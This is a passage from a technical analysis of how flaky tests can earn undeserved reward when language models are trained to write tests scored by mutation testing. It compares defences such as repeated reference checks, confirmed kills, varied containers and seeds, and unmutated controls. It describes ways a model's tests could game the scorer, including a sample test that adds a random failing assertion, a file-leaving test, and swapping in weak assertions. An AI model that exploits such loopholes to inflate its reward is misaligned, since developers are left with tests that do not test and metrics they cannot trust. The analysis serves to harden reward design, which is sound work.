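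A single useless test thus scores very little on average after five checks, but ten of them together still score about 50% on average, as high as the mutation score of the model that Huang and colleagues trained. To reach that score, a model would have to write ten tests that each fail about one time in six, for unrelated reasons, which is harder than writing one. The checks also move the highest-scoring failure probability away from the one half that a simple coin flip gives, but a test can match the new probability by comparing a random number with a different threshold.

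Repeated checks have a larger effect on tests that detect something. If a test truly detects a share *s* of the mutants, its expected score with *K* checks is

(1 − p)ᴷ × (s + (1 − s)p).

Raising *p* slightly above zero gains about (1 − s)p in false kills and loses about Ksp in real ones, because the test is now more likely to fail a check. Flakiness pays only if the gain is larger, which requires

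s < 1/(K + 1).

If a small *p* isn't worthwhile, a larger one isn't either. Five checks lower the threshold from one half to one sixth, and thirty lower it to about 3%.

When a scheme credits each test only for new kills, *s* is the test's share of the mutants that are still alive. In the example by Huang and colleagues, the second test kills 2 of the 60 remaining mutants, so *s* is 3.3%. Five checks would leave an incentive to make that test flaky, and thirty would be barely enough to remove it. If a test detects nothing new, some flakiness can always increase its reward, however many checks are run, unless there is a penalty for failing a check.

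Penalizing tests that fail on the reference implementation therefore catches more flaky tests when each test is run more times. A test that fails on 5% of runs (*p* = 0.05) is penalized 5% of the time with one run, 23% with five and 79% with thirty. Wang and colleagues require each test to pass on every correct program in the group, which has a similar effect without adding runs for this purpose.

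A scoring program could also reject the whole suite if any test fails any of the *K* checks. If *x* is the chance that all the tests pass a single run, the expected false score is xᴷ(1 − x). This has the same form as the score of a single test, so it has the same maximum. With five checks, a useless suite's expected score is at most 6.7%, however many tests it contains.

However, an honest suite would then lose all its reward over one wrong expected value. Even after training with Ockhamareto, only 68.8% of tests passed on the reference implementation, so this rule would reject many suites that contain useful tests. Dropping only the failing tests gives the model more to learn from but leaves the ten-test loophole open.

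More checks also reject more sound tests if the machines are unreliable. If stalls in the sandbox make every test fail 1% of the time, a sound test fails at least one of five checks 5% of the time and at least one of thirty 26% of the time. Berndt and colleagues mention a similar compromise at SAP, between running tests enough times to find every flaky one and running them so many times that noise from the environment is mistaken for flakiness.

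### Confirming each kill

Rerunning a test that has failed catches rare flakiness in fewer runs than rerunning one that has passed. A test with *p* = 0.02 that has just failed by chance will pass the next run 98% of the time. In Gruber and colleagues' data, a typical flaky test took 170 runs to expose, but once a test had failed, one more run was enough to reveal most of the flaky ones with 95% confidence. Many development teams already rerun failed tests before looking for a bug.

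A scoring program can do the same with kills. Under a rule of confirmed kills, a mutant counts as killed only if the same test fails on it *J* times in a row. A useless test then earns on average

(1 − p)ᴷ × pᴶ,

which is largest at p = J/(K + J). With five reference checks and three failures required, the best *p* is 0.375 and the expected score is about 0.005. Ten such tests would earn about 5%, compared with 50% when a single failure is enough. The time-stamp test would falsely kill fewer than one mutant in 100,000.

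Requiring the same test to fail on every run lowers the false score. Suppose a suite has ten useless tests whose *p* is one in six. If the program only records whether the suite as a whole failed, a different test can fail on each of the three runs. The expected false score is then about 15%, compared with 2% if the program tracks each test separately. Ockhamareto's scoring program already records which test killed which mutant, so it could apply the stricter rule.

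A real kill normally passes confirmation, because a deterministic test that fails on a mutant once will fail on it every time. The exceptions are mutants that make a stable test flaky. If a test detects such a mutant but fails on only half the runs, it will fail three times in a row only one time in eight, so the model will usually get no credit. Parry and colleagues describe this kind of flakiness as a threat that earlier work on mutation testing had neglected.

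Shi and colleagues have already used repeated runs in mutation testing. The calculation for confirmation holds only if every run starts from a clean state, because leftover state can make a test fail every time.

### What the extra runs cost

A reference check is cheap because a suite needs it only once, no matter how many mutants there are. Confirmation costs extra runs for every mutant that appears to be killed. If *M* is the number of mutants and *D* the number on which the suite fails at first, scoring takes

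K + M + (J − 1)D

suite runs. With 50 mutants, 25 of them killed, this comes to 51 runs without any repetition (one on the reference implementation and 50 on the mutants). Five reference checks bring it to 55. Confirming each of the 25 kills with two further runs adds 50, for a total of 105.

How much repeated runs lengthen training depends on the share of training time spent running tests, which was about 60% for Ockhamareto. If test time grows in proportion to the number of suite runs and the rest stays the same, total training time increases as follows.

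| Reference checks *K* | Failures required *J* | Suite runs | Increase in training time | Highest false score of one useless test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 51 | none | 25% |
| 5 | 1 | 55 | 5% | 6.7% |
| 30 | 1 | 80 | 34% | 1.2% |
| 55 | 1 | 105 | 64% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 3 | 105 | 64% | 0.5% |
| 30 | 2 | 105 | 64% | 0.06% |

Going from one check to five removes almost three quarters of the reward a flaky test could earn and takes only 5% more time. The last three rows all use 105 runs, but thirty checks with two required failures are about nine times as effective as five checks with three required failures. The two measures complement each other because the checks remove tests that fail often, while requiring a second failure removes most of the reward that rare failures could earn. If the suite killed more mutants, confirmation would take more runs and reference checks would compare more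 favourably.

Ockhamareto's smallest model trained for about 18 hours on eight graphics processors. Five reference checks would add less than an hour, while any of the schemes with 105 runs would extend the training to about 29 hours.

These estimates assume that every suite run takes equally long, but a mutant that causes an endless loop runs until a time limit stops it, and confirming that kill means waiting for the limit again. Tests run on ordinary processors, so developers could shorten the wait by adding machines. The scoring program can also save runs by stopping as soon as a test fails a reference check or passes on a mutant it had appeared to kill.

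Other figures from Huang and colleagues suggest that the extra time could be much shorter. They report that scoring a suite takes about one second and that each training node has 128 parallel sandbox workers. At that speed, the 61,440 suites of the full run would need only about eight minutes, whereas 60% of 18 hours is almost 11 hours. The one-second figure may leave out the time spent starting sandboxes or waiting for the slowest suite in a batch. If this overhead takes up most of the 11 hours, extra test runs would lengthen training less than the table indicates, as long as they can reuse a sandbox.

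Some suites need more runs than others. Kim and colleagues recommend a few repetitions for each change to a program, more for nightly testing, and the most before a release or for tests with a history of flakiness. In training, the scoring program could check every suite five times and run a small sample far more often. At 51 runs per suite, Ockhamareto's full training run would involve about 3.1 million suite runs. Running 100 saved suites another 200 times each on the reference implementation would add 20,000 runs, or 0.6%, and would have an 87% chance of exposing a test that fails 1% of the time. Sampling from both the beginning and the end of training would also indicate whether the share of flaky tests had grown.

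## Which flaky tests do repeated runs miss?

Thirty runs on the reference implementation will expose nearly every test that fails half the time if the runs are independent, which the detection formula requires. But many flaky tests depend on a condition that can stay the same through all thirty runs, such as the hash seed or the load on the machine, and then thirty runs may reveal no more than a single run would.

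Let p(c) be the probability that a test fails under condition *c*, and let *p* be its average over all conditions. If *n* runs share one condition, the chance that they all pass is the average of

(1 − p(c))ⁿ.

When all *n* runs share the same condition, the chance that they all pass is never smaller than (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance if the runs were independent, and it can be much larger. In the extreme case, the condition fully determines the result, so p(c) is always 0 or 1. All *n* runs then pass with probability 1 − p, however large *n* is.

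If the mutant runs take place under the same condition as the reference check, the test passes on the mutants too and earns no undeserved reward. If each mutant run has a new condition, the test's expected false score is p(1 − p), the same as if the scoring program had checked it only once.

### Runs that share a process or a container

Suppose a scoring program loads the distinct-words test once, runs it thirty times in the same process, and then starts a new process for every mutant. The thirty runs share one hash seed, so the test passes all of them half the time. When it does, it then fails on about half of the mutants it can't detect, so its false score averages 25% over all attempts. If each of the thirty runs had its own process, the test would pass them all about once in a billion attempts.

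Starting a new process for every run, though, hides non-idempotent tests that leave changed state in memory. Starting a new container also hides those that leave files behind. The table gives the chance that each of three flaky tests passes all thirty reference runs.

| Where the 30 runs take place | Distinct words | Test that leaves a changed counter in memory | `test_save_words` |
|---|---|---|---|
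| All in one process | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| A new process each, in one container | one in a billion | 100% | 0% |
| A new container each | one in a billion | 100% | 100% |

No single row of the table catches all three tests, but a mixture would. Two runs in the same process expose both tests that leave state behind, because each passes the first run and fails the second. The other 28 runs can each use a new process to catch the third test.

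The last row is risky if the mutants share a container. `test_save_words` would pass all thirty checks if each ran in a clean container. In a container shared by 50 mutants, it would pass on the first, leave its file behind, and fail on the other 49. It would score 98% without detecting anything.

Studies of flaky tests can miss the same kinds of tests. Alshammari and colleagues cleaned up after every run, which made their runs closer to independent but also removed the leftover files that would have exposed a test like `test_save_words`. Gruber and colleagues split their 200 runs of each suite into at least five batches, each in its own container, partly to detect problems with the environment. For a condition that stays constant within a container, 200 runs in five containers amount to only five independent runs. If such a condition makes a test fail in 10% of containers, five containers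 will reveal the failure 41% of the time, whereas 200 independent runs would almost always reveal it.

### Orders that a library doesn't guarantee

Running the distinct-words test in new processes exposes its flakiness because Python picks a new hash seed for each process. A Java version could pass every time. Java sets don't guarantee any order either, but a set of strings built in the same way usually comes out in the same order in every process. Shi, Gyori and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Assumptions on Deterministic Implementations of Non-deterministic Specifications*, describe it as typical for the specification to permit several results while the implementation always produces the same one.

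A test may expect items in the order a library currently returns them, even though the library doesn't guarantee that order. Such a test gives the same result in every repeated run, even in ten thousand of them, but may start to fail when a new version of the library stores the items differently. Ke and Marinov (2025), in *Evaluating NonDex for Modern Java Ecosystem*, call such tests implementation-dependent. One of their examples of a method with no guaranteed order lists the fields of a class.

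To find these tests, a tool has to vary the order itself. *NonDex*, by Gyori, Lambeth and colleagues, presents a tool of the same name for detecting wrong assumptions about Java's libraries. When the specification allows a method to return its results in more than one order, the tool picks one of those orders at random, so a test that relies on one particular order fails on some runs. *Domain-Specific Fixes for Flaky Tests with Wrong Assumptions on Underdetermined Specifications* (2021) reports that NonDex detected 275 tests with such assumptions in 200 open-source Java projects.

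If a scoring program uses the same Java version for every run, such a test rarely gets a false kill by chance, but it can still earn reward by failing on a harmless change. A set's order can depend on its initial size, so a mutant that changes only that size may return the right words in a different order. The test then fails on every run and the program records a kill, although the mutant still meets the function's specification. This isn't strictly a false kill, because the planted fault did cause the failure, but the program still rewards an incorrect test.

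### The order of the tests

Repeating a suite in a fixed order can't expose a test that fails only in other orders. *iDFlakies* (Lam, Oei and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that reruns Java test suites in the original order, in random orders and in reverse. When a test fails in a new order, the tool runs that order again up to the failing test. If the test fails again, and passes in the original order, the tool classifies it as order-dependent. If it passes in the rerun, something other than the order must have caused the first failure.

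The researchers compared five ways of ordering the tests on 183 projects.

| Order of the tests | Order-dependent tests found | Other flaky tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0 | 40 |
| Test classes shuffled | 40 | 53 |
| Classes, and tests within them, shuffled | 162 | 74 |
| Test classes reversed | 22 | 10 |
| Classes, and tests within them, reversed | 47 | 9 |
| All five together | 184 | 122 |

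The comparison isn't quite fair, because the tool made about 31,000 runs with both classes and tests shuffled but only 12,000 in the original order. More runs in the original order might have found more of the other flaky tests, but they would never have found an order-dependent one.

Running a test suite in reverse order is a useful first check that takes little compute. Among suites known to contain flaky tests, half of the fully reversed runs had at least one flaky failure, compared with 2.7% of runs in the original order. Reversal puts every later test before the earlier ones, so it exposes any test that fails whenever a particular later test runs first. It can miss tests that fail only in rarer arrangements, and random orders eventually found many more flaky tests.

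The number of random orders needed depends on the other tests in the suite. With one polluter and one victim, a random order puts the polluter first half the time, so five random orders miss the problem about 3% of the time. Some suites contain a cleaner, a test that happens to reset the shared state. The victim then fails only if the polluter runs before it and the cleaner doesn't run between them. This happens in two of the six possible orders of the three tests, so five random orders miss the problem about 13% of the time. Lam and colleagues suspect that cleaners are common, because random orders produced failures much less often than they had expected.

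An order-dependent test earns undeserved reward only if the scoring program runs it differently on the mutants. Suppose the program runs a whole suite in order on the reference implementation but, to save time, runs the tests one by one in separate processes on each mutant. `test_lookup` passes every reference check because `test_store` has already put an entry in the shared dictionary, but it fails on every mutant because the dictionary is empty. Thirty reference checks in the usual order wouldn't prevent this. A scoring program could plausibly work this way, since mutation testing takes a lot of computation and designers look for runs to skip. Lam and colleagues warn that common ways of speeding up testing, such as running only some of the tests or running them in parallel, can trigger such failures.

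### The load on the machine

A scoring program may make all its reference checks within a few seconds, while the machine is busy or idle throughout, so it can miss tests that fail only under a different load. In *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests*, Silva, Gruber and colleagues (2023) ran the tests of 52 Java, JavaScript and Python projects 300 times under each of many limits on processor time, memory, disk and network. They found 86 flaky tests without limits and 608 over all the settings. Part of the increase comes from the additional runs, which were at least 15 times as many as the runs without limits. However, 283 of the 608 tests failed at a significantly different rate under at least one limit than without any.

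One of these tests runs a small piece of JavaScript inside a Java program that stops scripts from using too much processor time or memory. It failed 2 of 300 runs on a machine with four processor cores, and 80 of 300 with a tenth of a core. If a scoring program ran its reference checks with four cores and the mutants with a tenth of a core, this test would have an 82% chance of passing all thirty checks, and would then falsely kill 27% of the mutants it can't detect. Its average false score would be 22%, compared with about 0.5% if both stages used four cores. A tenth of a core is an extreme limit, but a server that scores hundreds of suites at once may also leave some tests short of processor time.

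In Java and JavaScript, limits on processor time exposed more resource-dependent tests than any other kind of limit. In Python, memory limits exposed more than processor limits did, although most of the tests they exposed came from one project, setuptools. Few tests required an unusual combination of limits. Only 24 of the 283 showed a significant difference in just one of the 15 restricted settings, so a scoring program could find most such tests by trying a few settings.

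However, reducing resources doesn't always make failures more common. A test for the networking library Java-WebSocket checks that a connection is in the middle of closing. It can fail on a fast machine because the connection has already closed, or on an overloaded one because the connection is still open. The test failed 14 times in 300 runs with full resources, as few as four times with slightly less, and up to 69 times under much tighter limits. Running it only with slightly reduced resources could make it look more reliable than it is.

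Another approach is to add load while the tests run. In *Shake It! Detecting Flaky Tests Caused by Concurrency with Shaker*, Silva, Teixeira and d'Amorim describe a tool that starts extra programs to compete with the tests for the processor and memory. It uses a sample of known flaky tests to choose how much load to apply. In one example, a test for a podcast app allows one second for an episode to start playing. The test failed in 11 of 50 ordinary runs and in all 50 runs under the most effective load.

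The researchers first ran the tests of 11 Android apps 50 times each and found 75 flaky tests. They used 35 of these to choose the loads and kept 40 for the evaluation. Shaker found 38 of the 40 within 14 runs, while ordinary reruns found 15 within 43 runs and none after that. Shaker also found 61 flaky tests that the original 50 runs had missed, 45 of them in its first three runs.

Ordinary reruns had found all 40 tests earlier, but 25 of them didn't fail again in 43 further runs. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this. About half of the 75 tests had failed in more than 10 of the original 50 runs, and 43 more runs should have exposed nearly all of that half again. Conditions probably differed between the two sets of runs, although the researchers don't discuss the difference. Shaker's advantage may also be smaller for tests of small functions, which rarely wait for background work as tests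 of Android apps often do.

Researchers who want comparable results usually hold the load constant. Berndt and colleagues gave each container for their C++ tests a fixed amount of computing power. They also used a dedicated server instead of SAP's central testing system, which spreads tests over more than 1,000 servers. They acknowledge this setup restricts the kinds of flakiness they could observe. They had good reason to limit each container's resources, because in early trials some generated tests crashed the server, including one that tried to reserve a huge amount of memory. Without such limits, one generated test could slow down other suites and make their tests fail.

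### The network and the date

Some conditions persist for minutes or hours. When a server goes down, every test that needs it will fail until the server is back. *Systemic Flakiness* measured such joint failures in the 10,000 runs per project that Alshammari and colleagues had recorded. For two flaky tests that fail in the sets of runs *A* and *B*, it defines their distance as

1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

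where the fraction is the number of runs in which both tests fail, divided by the number in which at least one does. The distance is 0 if the tests always fail together and 1 if they never do. The researchers grouped tests with small distances into clusters and found that 606 of 810 flaky tests (75%) belonged to one. The average cluster contained 13.5 tests. In one project, two login tests failed in exactly the same 8 runs out of 10,000, each time because a server had refused the connection.

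Network problems contributed to 25 of the 45 clusters, and faulty outside services or libraries to 14. The clusters were concentrated in 10 of the 22 projects with flaky tests. Tests also fail together outside open-source projects. *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (2026), a study of issue reports about SAP HANA, includes 127 reports each linked to several tests.

These studies show that different tests fail in the same run, but they don't show that one test fails in several consecutive runs. The results of runs close together in time are probably correlated too, because a server that is down for one run will often still be down a few seconds later.

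Flaky failures that cluster in time produce fewer false confirmed kills than independent failures do. Suppose a server goes down once every 100 hours on average and stays down for an hour, so a test that needs it fails about 1% of the time. If running the mutants takes one minute after the reference check, the chance that an outage begins in that minute is about one in 6,000. When one does, the test fails on all the remaining mutants, which are half of the total on average. The expected false score is therefore about 0.008%, compared with 1% for a test that fails independently at the same overall rate.

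Persistence makes undeserved reward much rarer, but repeated runs catch almost none of the cases that remain. A test that passes once just before the outage would pass thirty times, and one that fails once during the outage would fail three times in a row. A second reference check after the mutant runs would be more useful, because the test would still be failing. That check would also expose `test_save_words` if it ran in the mutants' container.

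The date persists even longer than an outage. Suppose `due_date` returns the day after a given date:

```python
def test_due_tomorrow():
    today = datetime.date.today()
    assert due_date(today).day == today.day + 1
```

This test fails on the last day of every month, when the next day is the first. On any other day, repeated runs all pass unless they continue past midnight. The test rarely produces a false kill, because the reference check and the mutant runs nearly always happen on the same day. But if developers store the test and later use it to grade other programs, it will reject every correct program on the last day of the month. Repeated runs could catch it if the scoring program gave the test a different date each time. *Systemic Flakiness* suggests simulating the clock to repair a small cluster of tests that failed together because of the system clock. A scoring program could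 use the same technique to change the date.

Some time-dependent tests fail without such a long wait, because the clock changes enough from one run to the next. Silva, Gruber and colleagues describe two tests in the program Timely that use the current time to generate random numbers. These tests failed eight times in 300 runs on an unrestricted machine, and between one and twelve times under the various limits.

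### Useful tests that fail only sometimes

More varied conditions expose more flaky tests, but some of those tests are right. Here is a function that adds one to the count of a word, with a test that calls it from two threads:

```python
def add_word(counts, word):
    old = counts.get(word, 0)
    counts[word] = old + 1

def test_parallel_counts():
    counts = {}
    run_in_two_threads(add_word, counts, "red", times=1000)
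    assert counts["red"] == 2000
```

The helper `run_in_two_threads` makes each thread call the function 1,000 times. The final count is usually 2,000, but occasionally both threads read the same count before either stores a new one, and one of the two additions is lost. This is a race condition, a bug whose effect depends on the timing of the threads. If the function is supposed to work with several threads, the test has found a real bug in the reference implementation.

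A reference check counts the failure against the test. If the race occurs in 5% of runs, the test fails at least one of thirty checks 79% of the time, and the scoring program drops it. Extra load can make the race more frequent, so better methods of exposing flaky tests also reject more of the useful ones.

Repeated runs can't separate these useful tests from bad ones. If the function was never meant to work with several threads, the same test with the same failures is wrong. Someone has to read the function's specification to tell which is the case.

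Luo and colleagues studied how developers repaired flaky tests and found that real examples aren't rare. Lam and colleagues note that developers keep flaky tests in their suites because the tests sometimes detect real faults. Silva, Teixeira and d'Amorim cite a study by Rahman and Rigby in which software released despite flaky failures crashed more often than software released without any. This is only a correlation, and complicated changes may cause both flaky failures and crashes, but it is a reason not to dismiss every flaky failure.

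A test may also trigger a race so rarely that it passes every check. In *FlakeRepro*, Leesatapornwongsa, Ren and Nath attribute most flakiness in unit tests to concurrency, meaning the interaction of threads. They explain that reproducing such a failure requires the threads to take their steps in a specific order. Repeated runs on one lightly loaded machine may never produce that order.

During training, both errors favour single-threaded tests. A test that calls `add_word` from a single thread always passes on the reference implementation and can detect most ordinary planted faults. The test with two threads detects the same faults but is sometimes rejected or penalised. It could receive a higher reward only if the mutants included threading faults and the right timing occurred to expose them. Training would therefore probably teach the model to avoid writing concurrent tests, although no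 experiment has tested this.

### What a fixed procedure would select

During training, a model earns reward for any test that passes the reference check and then fails on the mutants. The reward therefore depends on the processes, containers, test orders and machines used for the runs, as well as on the formula that counts kills. If a condition stays constant across the reference runs but changes in the mutant runs, a test that depends on it can earn undeserved reward, and more reference runs under the same condition won't prevent this. This is an inference from how such training works, and none of the studies of test order, load or joint failures trained a model.

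Suppose a model writes flaky tests like the distinct-words test as often as ones like `test_save_words`. The scoring program checks every test in 30 fresh containers, then runs 50 mutants in one shared container. The distinct-words test almost always fails at least one check and earns no reward, while `test_save_words` passes every check and kills 49 of the 50 mutants. Training therefore makes tests like `test_save_words` more common and tests like the other less common. This can happen even if the model doesn't understand containers, as long as it occasionally writes a test like `test_save_words` and receives the reward.

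A condition that stays the same in the reference and mutant runs has a weaker effect. On most days, the test with the due date earns the same reward as a sound test, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. Such tests could remain as common in the model's output as they were before training.

Developers might not notice either effect. If they measured flakiness before and after training with the same thirty fresh containers, they would count the tests of the distinct words but not those that leave a file behind. The measured rate would fall even if the true rate had risen. Running the saved tests twice in the same container would reveal the increase.

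## What works besides running the tests again?

A test generator can control the sources of variation that make tests flaky. EvoSuite, a search-based generator for Java, does this by default. Rerunning a test can expose flakiness but doesn't change its cause.

EvoSuite replaces calls whose results vary, such as those to Java's random number and calendar classes, with substitutes it controls. It gives the program a virtual file system and a virtual network, so a full disk or a slow server can't make a test fail. Before each test, it resets static variables, which can keep their values from one test to the next. Finally, it compiles and runs the finished suite and removes any tests that fail.

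Gruber and colleagues generated tests for the same Java projects with these measures off and on, then ran both sets 200 times.

| | Measures off | Measures on |
|---|---|---|
| Generated tests | 264,000 | 310,193 |
| Flaky even in a fixed order | 597 (0.22%) | 175 (0.06%) |
| Flaky only in random orders | 3,235 (1.23%) | 1,110 (0.35%) |
| All flaky tests | 3,832 (1.45%) | 1,285 (0.41%) |

The measures reduced the flaky rate by 71.7%, to less than half the rate for developers' tests. We can't tell which measure helped most, because the researchers switched them all on or off together. Order-dependent tests made up 86% of the remaining flaky tests, so the resets evidently miss some of the state that tests share.

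The researchers also read 57 of the tests that were still flaky when run in a fixed order. Only two were flaky because of randomness, compared with 23 of 113 when the measures were off. However, the measures had introduced the cause of the flakiness in 34 of the 57.

In 18 of these 34 tests, EvoSuite expected an error and checked which class had raised it. Java compiles frequently used code into machine code while a program runs, which can remove a class from the error's stack trace. When that happens, the test passes before compilation and fails after it. This could produce false kills if a scoring program ran the reference implementation in a fresh process and then many mutants in one long-running process. The other 16 tests sometimes failed because function calls were nested too deeply. EvoSuite has a limit to prevent this, but its check is nondeterministic and lets some errors through.

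The 71.7% reduction may not carry over to tests written by language models, which can call anything the sandbox allows. *COVERUP* (Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger, 2024) describes a tool that uses a language model to write Python tests for code that existing tests don't execute. The tool prompts the model to clean up after each test, but some tests still left changed state behind. One test tried to clean up by deleting global constants it had overwritten, which made other tests fail.

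CoverUp therefore runs each test in its own process by default. This protects other tests from changes in memory, but not from files such as the one that `test_save_words` leaves behind.

### Seeds and frozen clocks

A scoring program can give every Python process the same hash seed. The result of the distinct-words test then no longer varies by chance, so the test gets no false kills.

The test is still wrong. If developers keep it and run it with Python's usual random seeds, it will fail half the time. It would be better to run five reference checks with five different seeds, then run all the mutants with one of those seeds. The test would pass all five checks only one time in 32, and even then it would get no false kills.

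Setting the seed of the random number generator can also hide a wrong assertion. Here is a function that simulates a coin toss, with a test that sets the seed:

```python
def flip_coin():
    return "heads" if random.random() < 0.5 else "tails"

def test_flip_coin():
    random.seed(1)
    assert flip_coin() == "heads"
```

With seed 1, the first random number is about 0.134, so the test always passes. A mutant that replaces `<` with `>=` returns tails for that number, so the test always fails on it. But the mutant still simulates a fair coin, so it works as well as the original for anyone who only needs a random toss.

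This test would fail half the time without the line that sets the seed, and five reference checks would almost certainly reject it. Setting the seed makes it pass any number of checks and kill a harmless mutant on every run. This isn't strictly a false kill, because the planted change did cause the failure, but the test is still rewarded for asserting an accidental result. Gruber and colleagues recommend seeding to users of Pynguin, but note that other researchers have criticised it as a remedy for flakiness.

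Seeding also doesn't control every random number. Python's `os.urandom`, for example, gets its numbers from the operating system and ignores the seed. A model that found such a source could still write a test that fails by chance.

Freezing the clock has similar benefits and limits. The test that compares a report's time stamp with the current time would always pass, because both readings would be the same. The test with the due date would also always pass if the clock were frozen mid-month, so the scoring program would have to vary the frozen date to expose the test's mistake.

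A frozen clock can also hide real faults. A function that measures elapsed time would always return zero, so the tests wouldn't catch a mutant that doubles the result. Freezing the clock also doesn't control how fast background threads run, so a test that pauses for a tenth of a second and expects a thread to have finished can still fail on a busy machine.

### Letting the model repair the test

CoverUp also tries to correct flaky tests. It runs each new test several times, and if any run fails, it sends the error message back to the model and asks for a corrected version. It does the same when a test raises an error on every run or doesn't increase coverage.

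Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger illustrate this with a test for mimesis, a Python package that generates random data about invented people. The test gets a random blood type from mimesis and checks that it appears in a list of eight valid types. The model wrote two of them as 0− and 0+, with the digit zero, but mimesis uses the letter O, so the test fails whenever mimesis returns a type O.

If all eight blood types are equally likely, *p* is 0.25. Five runs would then reveal the mistake 76% of the time, and the error message should show the model which value was missing from its list. A fixed seed would be less useful because three times out of four it would produce a person whose blood type is on the list, and the wrong list would pass every run.

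The researchers don't report how many flaky tests the model repaired. They found that continuing the conversation accounted for nearly 40% of CoverUp's successful tests, but that figure includes repairs of ordinary errors and of tests that added no coverage. They also left mimesis out of the benchmark because its random data make it hard to generate tests that aren't flaky, so the benchmark excludes the kind of program for which the repair step would matter most.

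*Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-4 saw only the test code. The model repaired 58% of the flaky tests whose fault lay in that code, but couldn't repair other kinds.

A model can also stop a test from failing without correcting it. It could replace the list of blood types with an assertion that the result "is not None", and CoverUp would accept the new test if it increased coverage. A reward based on mutants would discourage this, because the weaker assertion would kill fewer of them.

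Like the retries in Rajan's procedure, several rounds of repair give a flaky test more chances to pass. If the model submitted the blood-type test unchanged in three rounds, there would be a 56% chance that at least one submission passed all five runs. A scoring program could reduce this risk by recording which assertions had already failed and running them more times after a supposed repair.

### Predicting flakiness from the test code

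If a program could recognise flaky tests by reading them, it could avoid most repeated runs. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* describes an experiment in which three language models (GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3-Coder-480b) labelled Java tests as flaky or not flaky. The researchers tried a short prompt, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one that also included six worked examples.

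They used two datasets. In the first, IDoFT, 85% of the 3,813 tests were flaky, and the rest were repaired versions of flaky tests. The second, FlakeBench, contained 8,574 tests, of which 280 had both passed and failed over 100 runs.

The researchers scored the labels with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect classification. The best scores were 0.27 on IDoFT and 0.17 on FlakeBench. On F1, another common measure, no model beat a rule that calls every test flaky on IDoFT.

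The labels also changed when the researchers repeated the experiment, even though they had set the models to choose the most probable continuation at each step. For GPT-4o with the step-by-step prompt, up to a quarter of the FlakeBench labels differed between two repetitions.

Earlier studies had reported much better classifiers, with F1 scores above 0.9. In one of those studies, the classifier scored 0.915 on one project even though it called every test flaky. In another project, most of the repaired tests had the same line added, `Enums.iterations=0;`. Looking for `iterations = 0` was enough to score 0.96, but that would be useless on tests from other projects.

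FlakeBench suggests how such a classifier would perform as a penalty during training. The best combination, GPT-OSS-120b with the short prompt, flagged 53% of the flaky tests, but only 10% of the tests it flagged were flaky. This implies that it also flagged about 16% of the stable tests. If 0.3% of a model's tests were flaky and these rates carried over, the classifier would penalise about 100 stable tests for every flaky one.

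A large enough penalty could still remove the average gain from flakiness, because the classifier flags flaky tests more often than stable ones. With a single reference check, a useless test with *p* = 0.5 scores 0.25 more on average than a useless stable test. Cancelling this advantage would require a penalty of about 0.25 / (0.53 − 0.16) = 0.68, which would also lower the scores of stable tests by about 0.11 on average. Five reference checks reduce the highest possible gain to 0.067 without penalising stable tests.

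The average also holds only if the model keeps writing the same kinds of flaky tests, but training would favour flaky tests that the classifier misses, which could include tests like the distinct-words one. The penalty could also discourage useful tests of threads, files and random numbers. Using such a classifier as a penalty would therefore not be safe.

A classifier could be more useful for choosing which tests to run more often. Running only the flagged tests, 200 times each, would take about as many runs as running every test 32 times. It would expose 46% of flaky tests with *p* = 0.01, compared with 28% for running every test. For flaky tests with *p* = 0.05, it would expose 53%, compared with 81%, so the classifier would help only with rare failures.

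Its predictions might improve if it could also read the function under test, which a scoring program always has. In preliminary manual trials, the researchers found that adding relevant context could help, but they did not measure by how much. The three models they tested are also no longer the strongest available.

### Checking that the test reached the fault

A scoring program can also allow for flaky tests by changing which failures it counts as kills. In their mutation-testing study at Facebook, Beller and colleagues added a logging call to each planted fault to record which tests executed the faulty code, and they ignored failures of tests that hadn't. Facebook also disabled persistently flaky tests.

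Beller and colleagues believed this use of logging was new, but Shi and colleagues had already added a similar check to PIT.

The check is most useful in a large program, where most tests never execute the mutated code. Suppose a suite has 1,000 tests, each failing independently with probability 0.001, and none of them detects a particular mutant. Without the check, at least one test falsely kills the mutant about 63% of the time. If only ten tests execute the mutated code, the check reduces this to about 1%.

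The number of tests that execute the changed code also matters in automatic program repair, where a tool keeps a patch only if all the relevant tests pass. Cordy, Papadakis and colleagues calculate that flaky failures cause the tool to reject a correct patch with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ,

where *T* is the number of tests that execute the patched code. With ten tests that each fail 5% of the time, the tool would wrongly reject the patch 40% of the time.

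The check does nothing about a flaky test that does execute the faulty code. When a model writes tests for a function as small as `distinct_words`, this includes nearly all of them. A model could even combine a call to the function with an unrelated random failure:

```python
def test_words_exist():
    assert distinct_words("red blue")
    assert random.random() > 0.3
```

The first assertion executes the function, and the second fails 30% of the time. The check would count each failure as a kill.

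The check rejects a kill that depends on leftover state only if the test fails before it reaches the fault. `test_save_words` first asserts that `words.txt` doesn't exist. If the file is still there from an earlier run, the test fails before it calls `save_words`, so it never reaches a fault in that function and the check rejects the kill. The Activiti test with the shared counter would get past the check, because it runs the command before it fails on a counter of eight instead of four.

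The check may occasionally reject a failure that the planted fault caused. Parry and colleagues found 709 pairs of a test and a mutant in which the mutant made a stable test flaky. In 140 of them, the test never executed the changed line in the measured runs on the original code. The line may have run while the program was loading or in a separate process, where a per-test log could miss it.

### Unmutated copies as controls

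A scoring program could also include exact copies of the reference implementation among the mutants as controls. These copies contain no planted fault, so any kill recorded on one must be false.

Parry and colleagues used a similar design to find mutants that make stable tests flaky. They mixed runs of the original code and the mutants in random order, so that a network problem or a busy machine would affect both equally, and then compared the failure rates statistically. No published reward scheme appears to include such controls, so the rest of this discussion is a proposal supported by arithmetic but not by an experiment.

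Let *k* be the share of mutants a test kills and *f* the share of controls it kills, with both equal to zero if the test fails its reference check. The reward could then be

k − f.

Suppose the test truly detects a share *s* of the mutants and fails by chance with probability *p*. After it passes the reference check, it kills an average share s + (1 − s)p of the mutants and *p* of the controls. The difference is s(1 − p). Since it passes the check with probability 1 − p, its expected reward is

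s(1 − p)².

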